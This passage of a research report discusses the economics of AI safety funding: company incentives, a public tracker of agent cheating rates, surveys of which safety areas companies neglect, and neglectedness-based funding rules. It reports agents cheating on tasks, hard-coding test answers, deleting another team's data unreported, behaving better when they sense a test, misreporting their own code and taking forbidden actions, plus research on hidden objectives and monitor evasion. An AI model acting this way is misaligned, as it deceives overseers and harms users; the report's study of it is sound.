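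All ten agencies would gain if they paid the provider to collect more data, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit. With many more buyers, the provider alone may collect more data than each agency would have aimed for, so the agencies collect none. Any shortfall in the provider's investment then makes the chatbots themselves less safe. The provider invests even less if it charges by the amount of text processed instead of charging a flat fee.

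Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers total investment in the AI model, although a very strict one may lead agencies to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, found that weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and lack of competition between buyers. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider does not change anyone's investment, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability increases investment if training can prevent the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it mainly reduces everyone's profits, and investment may fall.

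Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, such as bad advice and offensive language, and excludes catastrophes. In the main version, only the agencies bear the losses from accidents, so harm to outsiders affects the result only if it brings the agencies a fine or bad publicity. The model also assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI does not let one drive the others out of business, and that extra safety data never makes a chatbot less useful. It further assumes that nobody gains by releasing a product early.

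The conclusions change less when Tsoy varies the number of suppliers. Rival providers strengthen the agencies' bargaining position and lower fees, but do not change investment as long as switching is costly. If agencies instead adopt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, they no longer benefit from the provider's continuing investment, and total safety investment is generally lower.

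### How often agents cheat

If the market reliably supplied dependable products, companies would struggle to sell an agent that often cheated at its work. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

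| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google | Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Several | Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Companies can sell a model that cheats in more than half of these runs. OpenAI brought the rate below 1%, so the problem is not too hard for every company. Either the slower companies do not know how OpenAI did it, which would fit the incentive to keep methods secret, or they have put their effort elsewhere. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so differences in companies' general attitudes to safety cannot explain the whole spread.

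Buyers may also have had no easy way to compare products. Developers produce most public data on the safety of their own models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. If this lack of independent information partly explains the wide spread, the spread should narrow as customers learn which agents cheat. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the results will start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as ability. However, Gray Swan earns money from private evaluations for AI developers, while it pays for the public tests itself and gives the data away. The comparison that would help customers most therefore depends on Gray Swan's willingness to fund it.

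A model may score low on cheating partly because it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the comparison very tentative because it covers one environment and the work took only a couple of days. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan scored both at 4.1%.

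Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheat on standard tasks cheat more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that developers' training may suppress cheating only when models can reach an honest solution. The same study found that simple changes to the working environment cut cheating by 88% without making agents less successful. A customer who can make those changes has less reason to pay extra for a more honest model.

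The UK AI Security Institute measured cheating by AI models on cybersecurity tasks, using another model to look for rule-breaking. It treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cheating. Every frontier model in the tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took those actions.

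Small differences in Gray Swan's ranking mean little, since Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The order also changes with the type of hazard. In tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the weakest, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed.

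None of these tests measures what a company spent or why. The tracker does not show whether customers abandoned the models that cheated most, or whether OpenAI improved its agents to increase sales, in response to the Hugging Face attack, or because its staff cared about the problem. Some of the improvement may even depend on publicly funded research. The spread in cheating is good evidence that competition does not guarantee a minimum standard, but a funder cannot use it to estimate how much cheating would remain if public money stopped.

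### Does alignment research pay for itself?

Cheating by AI agents is a problem for alignment research, and people disagree about whether companies need this research for commercial reasons. If they do, a public grant for it is open to the same objection as a grant for filtering offensive language, which is that someone would have paid for the work anyway.

The argument that reliability is profitable starts with businesses, the customers with the most to spend. They want agents that can take over office work, but they will hand over only as much as they trust an agent to do. They need it to follow instructions, protect private data and tell the truth about what it has finished. An agent that schemes, hiding its real aims while appearing to cooperate, would seriously endanger the business using it. Poor alignment may limit sales in this market more than lack of ability does. Developers have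 also put far more effort into ability and speed, so the next improvement in alignment may be easier to find.

Such research has plenty to fix. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026), an overview from a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, reports that modern agents often cheat. For example, they write answers directly into their code to pass automatic tests, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. Customers who pay for working software have good reason to object.

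The opposing argument is that alignment has commercial value, but other projects have more. Suppose a research team can spend a year either on an alignment project that would add $15 million to profits or on making the model cheaper to run, which would add $40 million. The alignment project is profitable, but a company with only one team to spare will choose the other. The gap may be larger for work on preventing future scheming or understanding a model's internal workings, because the benefits are distant and uncertain. A company running short of money may cut that work first, since it has to survive to see them.

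Both sides could be right about different parts of the field. Much depends on whether fixing the misbehaviour that customers see also fixes misbehaviour they don't see. Anthropic published evidence in August 2026 that favours the optimists. According to Faisal, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. A company that stops its models from cheating because customers dislike it may therefore also prevent some of the more serious misbehaviour.

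But training might also remove only the cheating that is easy to catch. When peralice first looked through the Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations seemed so honest that the grader appeared to be wrong. Looking more closely, peralice found that Fable had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that materially changed what the solution did. A customer who read the explanations as quickly as peralice first did would have accepted the work, so Anthropic would not have lost a sale.

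## Which areas of safety research do companies leave thin?

A company's motives suggest which problems it would leave alone, but a funder also needs to know what companies work on now. Two groups of researchers have sorted companies' papers by topic. Both found areas with little company research, but mostly different ones. The earlier group also forecast which areas would stay thin, and enough time has passed to check its forecast.

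### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. Delaney and colleagues drew up a list of 11 research areas from earlier agendas and conversations with experts, then looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on the companies' websites and in an online preprint archive. In the archive, they searched titles for safety-related terms and kept papers whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation.

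They found 80 papers and put each one in the area that fitted it best. The table gives their count for each area and their forecast of how company effort would change over the next few years.

| Area | What the researchers try to do | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 (39%) | No large fall |
| Interpretability | Work out from a model's internal numbers how it reasons | 19 (24%) | No large fall |
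| Robustness | Keep models working on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or inclinations | 9 (11%) | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce models' tendency to gather resources and influence | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Honesty | Get models to report accurately what they believe and how they reason | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
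| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Find ways of building AI that give stronger grounds for trust, such as proofs | 2 (3%) | Stays thin |
| Model organisms | Deliberately build models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 (1%) | Stays thin |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | Stays thin |
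| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it has the wrong aims | 0 | Some growth |

Since companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also judged how far work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Training a model on human feedback, such as people's ratings of its answers, does all three. It began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful and less likely to insult their users.

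Research on human feedback also includes ideas that are years from use. One is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning while a person judges. This might help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that would be useful sooner. A funder who avoided human feedback because it has the most papers would therefore miss some work that companies have little reason to do.

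Robustness has a third as many papers, but Delaney and colleagues thought it less neglected than this suggests. Companies have reasons to pay for it. Microsoft was embarrassed when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, which a more robust system would have avoided. Customers also need robust systems before they can use AI where mistakes are expensive. But companies have a good reason to keep their results secret, because a paper on how to block an attack may help attackers find a way round the defence.

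Publication counts also understate reliability work because companies keep more of it secret. Suppose a company completes 20 projects on robustness and 20 on interpretability, but publishes five on robustness and 15 on interpretability. A reader who counts its papers will conclude that it puts three times as much effort into interpretability.

The forecast for the areas that companies research least was also based on the companies' motives. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. It may also find it harder to defend itself in court, because it has shown that it knew how its products could go wrong. In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear whose system caused a failure, so no single developer expects to take the blame. Safety by design would require companies to move away from commercially successful methods when no alternative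 has been developed.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called sanyer objected to two of these judgements. Sanyer argued that if researchers tried to build deceptive models and found it difficult, that would be evidence that alignment is easy, and so a reason for less regulation. Sanyer also asked why control was missing from the list of areas likely to stay thin, since it had no papers and offered companies few benefits. According to the study, nothing about control conflicts with companies' interests, so they might take it up once outsiders had shown that it worked. Multi-agent safety had no papers either, so the different forecasts for the two areas came entirely from a judgement about companies' motives.

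### What the search missed

Arthur Conmy, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made the most specific criticism. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post sharing the study, Conmy estimated that the dataset missed about half of the team's output from the period. Conmy listed five missing papers and two blog posts. Two of the papers count as interpretability only under a broad definition, which Conmy thought fair because the study defined human feedback just as broadly.

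Delaney replied that most of these papers had not come up in either search because their titles lacked the search terms and Google DeepMind's website did not link to them. Delaney acknowledged this limitation but declined to add the papers, because adding them for one company after a complaint would make the comparison between companies inconsistent. For blog posts, the study had followed each company's own labels. It counted Anthropic's regular research updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website. It left out Google DeepMind posts that Conmy considered of comparable standard because Google DeepMind did not call them papers on its own site.

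Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24% of the total to 30% and lower human feedback from 39% to 36%, without changing the order of the areas. The missing papers matter more because they suggest that the search may also have missed work in areas where it found few papers or none. If a search has an even chance of finding any given paper, it will miss all three papers in a small area one time in eight, but all ten papers in a larger area less than one time in 1,000. On that assumption, a search that finds no papers in an area could easily have missed a few, but is unlikely to have missed an active field.

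The assumption fails if researchers in a field use their own vocabulary, because a search of titles may then miss nearly all of their work. This seems to have happened with multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had published a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate. One of the papers on these tests, *Melting Pot 2.0*, has none of the search terms in its title. Google DeepMind was therefore doing relevant work in an area where the table shows no papers.

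### Research on AI products in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies and compared all five with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Unlike Delaney and colleagues, they included research on what happens after a company releases a product.

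Companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and mostly about models before release. To see how much research dealt with the risks of AI in use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight topics, such as medicine, misinformation and copyright. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned at least one of these topics.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety. It comes from 67 papers out of 1,527, counted so that a company gets half a paper if half of the authors work there. Universities published more than twice as many papers as companies, so the next table converts these counts into rates to make the two easier to compare.

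| Topic | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Effects on users' behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
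| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.8 |

Accuracy is the clear exception to companies' general neglect of safety topics. Companies published on it at twice the universities' rate, as we would expect if they study the faults that customers notice and pay to avoid. They published on misinformation, which often harms people who never bought the product, at about a third of the universities' rate. For the smallest topics, such as copyright, one more paper would change the comparison.

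The 4% is only a rough measure of safety work because it comes from a keyword search. It may be too high, since Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research, and many of the rest may just describe a use for AI in a hospital or a bank. But the search could also miss relevant papers, which would make the figure too low. The medical terms they list are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper that mentions only doctors and patients might not be counted.

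Universities don't sell chatbots, yet only a slightly larger share of their papers covered these topics, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data. Companies hold the records of what users ask and how products respond, while researchers elsewhere have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few released collections of chats. If missing data is the obstacle, a grant to a university might achieve little, because the team would still lack those records. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted researchers access to the data, with legal protection for sharing and studying it.

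They found only four papers on content moderation and filtering in their whole database, yet companies routinely filter and monitor their products. A funder who took the small number of papers as a sign of neglect would be funding something that companies already pay for. The funder might still want to know whether the filters work, which an outsider cannot learn from four papers.

Companies also change how much they publish. Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may have withheld research for competitive reasons. If so, some areas will look thinner in later paper counts even if the company is doing as much research in them as before.

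### Why the two maps disagree

The two groups disagree mostly because they set out to count different things. Delaney and colleagues left out research on managing AI systems after release, so they could not have found a gap there. They were also concerned with large-scale harm, whereas Strauss and colleagues wanted companies to study problems such as lawsuits over invented legal citations.

The two groups also drew the boundaries between areas differently. Delaney and colleagues treated power-seeking as a small area of its own, with three papers. Strauss and colleagues used a classification that puts it under alignment, along with deception and the training that makes chatbots helpful. Alignment was one of their two busiest areas. A funder looking at that broader category could conclude that companies cover power-seeking well, even though most of the papers might be about getting a chatbot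 to follow instructions.

Strauss and colleagues also think that companies give too much weight to speculative future dangers, partly because of the influence of philosophers and researchers who worry about human extinction. They would probably not see a shortage of papers on deliberately deceptive models as the field's main problem. This difference in outlook depends on how one weighs a small chance of catastrophe against harm that is already happening, so a more careful count of papers would not settle it.

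Both studies found little company research on AI agents. Strauss and colleagues describe agent safety as "notably absent" at companies, despite the rapid growth of agent products. But they took part of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from the earlier study, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Their category is also broader than the earlier study's, covering the safety of single agents as well as interactions between agents.

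Neither map shows how neglected an area is overall, because that also depends on work done outside the companies. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea guessed that outside researchers might have produced more than 90 papers on unlearning alone. Delaney and colleagues report that a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning methods attracted entries from more than 1,000 teams. So a count of two company papers on unlearning doesn't mean that the topic lacks research overall. In the same discussion, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to counting papers at all, and thought that outside research had probably contributed more to safety in total than the companies' research.

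An area can also be thin because experts have lost hope in it. One example is agent foundations, a part of safety by design that tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation with mathematical precision. MIRI was long one of its main supporters, but moved away because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. For reasons like this, Delaney and colleagues warned that their study could not identify good funding opportunities on its own. A funder would also have to ask whether the research was promising, whether it might do harm and who was best placed to carry it out. Two of them, Delaney and Guest, later took a firmer line in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, calling on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

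### Checking the 2024 forecast

The forecast was weakest on model organisms. In March 2025, eight months after the dataset closed, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. They taught the model about supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it, and three succeeded. The researchers wanted to find out whether an outside inspection could detect a model with the wrong aims, which is hard to test on a model whose aims nobody knows.

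Researchers outside the large companies showed that a model trained to write insecure code could start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in several other ways and traced much of it to identifiable patterns inside the model. Retraining on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it. Anthropic continued this line of work in August 2026 with results on models that learned to cheat and then misbehaved more seriously.

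Delaney and colleagues had found one paper on model organisms in 31 months, so two prominent ones within the next eleven months suggest that the area grew. It is harder to say by how much, because they assigned each paper to only one area and might have filed OpenAI's study under interpretability. They had allowed for some growth because Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue it whatever the company's incentives, but they did not foresee that a second company would take it up.

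One likely reason is that coding agents began to cheat at work that customers were paying for, so an experiment on how models learn to cheat could help to fix a product. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues had assumed that experiments on deliberately flawed models would do little to improve a company's products. OpenAI's study also started from a finding made elsewhere, which is how Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to become interested in control.

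The forecast for multi-agent safety is harder to score. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million for outside researchers. The other backers are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The fund invites proposals on four topics:

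- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces
- how groups of agents develop abilities or failures that no single agent has
- the security of the systems that agents use to identify themselves and make commitments
- ways to monitor large numbers of agents and limit the harm they do together

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists two grant sizes, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The $10 million would fund ten grants at the higher limit or 33 at the lower. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, it would pay for 50 researcher-years. That is substantial for a young academic field but small compared with the companies' own research budgets.

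Google DeepMind is now helping to pay for research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, and it has been doing such research itself. *Schmidt Sciences*, a notice about the fund from the Israeli university Technion, names the company's paper *Distributional AGI Safety* as one of three that inspired the call. But Delaney and colleagues wrote only that the area might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academics. The fund combines public, charitable and company money, so we can't infer from it what companies would have done alone. Google DeepMind also does not say how much each backer contributed, so it is unclear how much of the $10 million is public money and whether the company would have covered that share itself.

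The motive that Delaney and colleagues doubted may also be stronger for some multi-agent problems than for others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI has a strong reason to prevent a repeat. The fund mainly concerns agents from different organisations. If one firm's buying agent and another's selling agent together disrupt a market, each developer can blame the other. A forecast limited to problems between different organisations' agents might still hold.

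The main new evidence on safety by design comes from software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about the security of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs. A computer can check each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Earlier proofs of this kind took years of expert labour. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

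These proofs are about ordinary programs, not AI systems. One shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. To prove something similar about a chatbot, researchers would first have to state in mathematical terms what it must never do, and nobody has defined deceiving a user as exactly as they can define a memory error. They would also need to understand much better how the model turns an input into an answer. The approach that Delaney and colleagues call Guaranteed Safe AI needs both the definitions and the understanding, and the October proofs provide neither.

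The forecast therefore still holds for the original goal, although formal verification, one of the tools it requires, now takes much less work. Companies have a commercial reason to develop that tool because customers want secure software. It already had public funding too. ARIA committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which pursues guarantees for AI systems, and *Funded projects* lists formal verification among the specialisms of the teams ARIA supports. If a model can now write routine proofs, a grant that pays experts to write them adds less than it did in 2024. A grant to work out what to prove about an AI system may add more, because researchers could use the answer sooner.

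Companies also seem to have moved into some areas where the study expected growth. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind paper on how well models can evade monitors and another on testing models for stealth. Both relate to control, for which the 2024 count was zero.

### How long a list of gaps stays useful

Part of the 2024 list was out of date within a year, which is shorter than many research grants. Suppose a ministry had read the study in September 2024, opened a call for proposals the following spring and started three-year projects on model organisms that autumn. By the time the projects started, both Anthropic and OpenAI would have published on the topic. The ministry could still have funded useful work, but it could no longer have justified the choice by saying that companies were ignoring the area.

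How long a gap lasts probably depends on its cause. If companies ignore a problem because current models don't yet show it, they could become interested as soon as the next model does. If proofs are too expensive, cheaper AI labour can change that within a year or two. A gap is likely to last longer where the harm falls on outsiders or nobody can tell which developer caused it, because better technology does not by itself give a company a reason to fund the research. The shortage of research on AI in everyday use may last as long as companies keep the relevant records to themselves. A funder who recorded the supposed cause of each gap would know which events should prompt a reassessment.

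Companies can also cut back on research in areas where they publish a lot. Interpretability was the second-largest area in 2024, but Anthropic produced most of the papers, which Delaney and colleagues thought might reflect that company's history and values more than any general incentive. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a model, after disappointing results. The team continued other interpretability work, so a table of area totals would not show the change. But the change could matter a great deal to an academic group that relied on the company to improve the tool.

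Some gaps may never appear on a list. Delaney and colleagues took their 11 areas from existing research agendas, so their table could not include an idea that nobody had yet written up. Arb Research acknowledges a similar limit in its review, which it says mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper. To find these gaps, a funder would have to invite proposals that fit none of the listed areas and judge each one without a count of papers.

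## Does heavy company spending make the next grant less useful?

Knowing where companies do little research helps a funder only if money does more good there than in a busy area. People usually expect it to because fewer of the easier discoveries have already been made. If this is right, company spending in an area makes the next grant there less useful, even if no company changes its budget in response to the grant.

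### Scoring a problem on three factors

The argument is best known from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed a way of comparing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, at what later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave the approach a mathematical form. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, multiplies three ratios:

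good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- **Importance** is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar brings.

This section uses "neglectedness" more narrowly than earlier sections, to mean only how little money and effort an area receives, because importance is a separate factor. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million budget by 10% and a $1 billion budget by 0.1%, so the area with the smaller budget is 100 times as neglected.

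80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. An area that receives $10 million a year gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion gets 4. If two problems' total scores differ by four points or more, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is the better choice. It treats a gap of three or less as a close call.

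### A hundred times the money, a hundredth of the return

The neglectedness score doesn't settle how fast returns fall, because the busy area might also be more tractable. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources does about the same amount of good. In symbols,

value = k · ln(R)

where R is the money already spent, ln is the natural logarithm, and k combines importance and tractability. The next dollar is worth k/R, the slope of this curve. If two areas have the same k and one has received 100 times as much money, the next dollar does a hundredth as much good there.

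Suppose a funder can give $1 million to either chatbot robustness, where companies have spent $1 billion, or multi-agent safety, where total spending is $10 million. If k is 100 for both, in some unit of harm prevented, the grant is worth about 0.1 units in robustness (100 × ln(1,001/1,000)) and 9.5 units in multi-agent safety (100 × ln(11/10)). The ratio is about 95 rather than 100 because $1 million is enough to use up some of the best opportunities in the smaller area. Robustness would be the better choice only if its k were more than about 95 times as large.

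Cotton-Barratt derived the rule from a simple model of a research field, in which problems vary enormously in difficulty and the hard ones are no more valuable to solve than the easy ones. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $100,000 each, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million. Researchers who start with the cheapest will solve the first ten for $1 million, the next ten for another $10 million and the last ten for another $100 million. Each batch does the same amount of good but costs ten times as much as the one before.

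The logarithmic rule roughly holds even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In Cotton-Barratt's model of 100 problems that researchers work on in parallel, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the return after 200, while the rule predicts a fifth. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, also found support in data on drug approvals and the history of research. But the approximation can fail where one discovery is worth far more than the rest, or near the beginning or end of a field, and much of AI safety research is young enough for this to matter.

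### Which company money counts?

The robustness example counted all $1 billion of company spending, but companies mostly pay to fix their own products. An engineer who adjusts a filter for one airline's booking assistant has probably not used up any idea that a university team would have pursued. R should include company spending only to the extent that it has used up opportunities the grant could otherwise have funded.

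If this is true of a tenth of the company money, R is $100 million and the robustness grant is worth 100 × ln(101/100), or about 1 unit. The multi-agent safety grant is still worth more, but less than ten times as much. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the gap shrinks from four points to two, so a fairly clear verdict becomes a close call. The tenth is a guess, and a funder could reach either verdict by choosing a different fraction.

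When 80,000 Hours scores how neglected a problem is, it usually leaves out what it calls indirect effort, meaning work by people who are pursuing profit or a neighbouring goal. It lowers the tractability score instead. If the evaluator is consistent, this gives the same result as counting indirect effort. Suppose funders spend $10 million on robustness for the public's benefit, while companies do another $90 million of equally useful work for their own reasons. Counting only the $10 million makes the area look ten times as neglected as counting all $100 million. But doubling that $10 million would increase the useful total by only 10%, so tractability is about a tenth of what it would be without the companies, which cancels the higher neglectedness score.

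An evaluator who leaves out company spending and forgets to lower tractability will overrate the area tenfold. *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025) describes a common form of this mistake, in which people define a problem broadly when they estimate its importance but narrowly when they add up the money spent on it. In AI safety, an evaluator would make this mistake by counting the benefit of preventing all AI accidents but only the spending labeled as safety.

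Past spending also matters, because the logarithmic rule applies to everything spent so far, while 80,000 Hours' table uses annual spending. A field that has received $10 million a year for 20 years has used $200 million, while one that has received $50 million a year for two years has used $100 million. The newer field looks five times as crowded by annual spending, although it has used half as much in total.

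The usefulness of a multi-year grant also depends on how much other funding arrives during its term. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored how neglected research areas were, out of ten. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs fell from 5 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, with a forecast of 1 for 2030. Agent foundations fell only from 9 to 8, with a forecast of 7. The scores are entirely subjective, but they illustrate how a funder might expect neglect to decline much faster in one area than in another.

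Effective altruists have had a similar dispute about universities. Some argued that AI safety was less neglected than it seemed, because many academics worked on related topics such as robustness and the interpretation of models. Others replied that research with other aims would rarely help with the hardest alignment problems, which need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. The disagreement is largely about how much to discount the academics' work. If 1,000 academics each contribute a fifth as much as a dedicated safety researcher, they are equivalent to 200 such researchers, but only 20 if each contributes a fiftieth as much.

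A further reply was that almost every cause has related work of this kind. Thousands of biologists study animals, but few people would say that animal welfare therefore gets plenty of attention. If indirect work increases R by a similar factor for every cause, the ranking of causes stays the same. This reply is less convincing for reliability, because customers pay for the related work and companies do an unusually large amount of it.

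### When earlier spending raises the return

Sometimes one funder's money makes the next funder's money more productive. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, points to set-up costs. If researchers must build a $900,000 simulated market before running experiments that cost $50,000 each, the first $1 million pays for two experiments and the next $1 million pays for 20. If a company built the market and shared it, the area would be less neglected, but the next $1 million grant would pay for ten times as many experiments.

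Feng argues that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve: they grow slowly at first, then rapidly, then level off. One of Feng's examples is solar power, which attracts vast investment but still has a small share of the electricity market. Two areas with very different budgets could therefore have the same marginal return, if one is before the steep part of the curve and the other is after it.

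Work on other problems brings almost no benefit until it is finished. *Against neglectedness* (Arepo, 2017) gives the example of eliminating an infectious disease. Some security work may be similar, since attackers may just use the tenth way into a system if the other nine are closed. If the whole job costs $50 million and companies have stopped after spending $45 million, the last $5 million is worth far more than the first, contrary to the logarithmic rule.

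This objection is weaker when nobody knows how much the job will cost. Cotton-Barratt contrasts research of unknown difficulty with giving every child a laptop, where planners could estimate the cost fairly well in advance. Imagine a breakthrough that is equally likely to need $1–10 million, $10–100 million or $100 million–$1 billion. Raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million adds a one-in-three chance of success for $9 million. The next one-in-three chance costs $90 million, and the last costs $900 million. Although success is all or nothing, the expected return on each dollar still falls roughly in line with the rule.

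### Areas that people avoid for good reason

An area may get little funding because nothing works there. 80,000 Hours gives the example of research on the causes of ageing, which few institutes pursue, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. It accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others are ignoring a problem for bad reasons.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (Sbehmer, 2018) shows that well-informed funders with the same aims can remove the link between neglectedness and marginal return. They move money to wherever it does the most good until the marginal return, k/R, is equal in every area they fund. An area with a k of 100 might then have $100 million, while an area with a k of 1 has $1 million. The next dollar does the same amount of good in both, but a newcomer who assumed they had the same k would think it did 100 times as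 much good in the area with less money.

AI companies know a lot about which safety techniques work, but they are not trying to do the most good. They may avoid an area because the research looks hopeless or because the benefits would go to people who aren't their customers, and only the second is a reason for public funding. Sbehmer therefore recommends looking for causes that other funders undervalue, rather than causes with little money. By that test, harm to people who aren't customers is a promising subject for public grants. Agent foundations is more doubtful, because MIRI, which had no product to sell, gave it up out of pessimism about the research.

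Sbehmer also questions whether returns to research diminish at all. When a commenter cited evidence that they do across many fields of science and technology, Sbehmer replied that this evidence concerns proportional progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds far more transistors. Whether proportional or absolute progress matters more depends on the funder's goal. If a safety funder cares about the number of attacks prevented, cutting successful attacks by the same percentage each year does less good over time because fewer remain.

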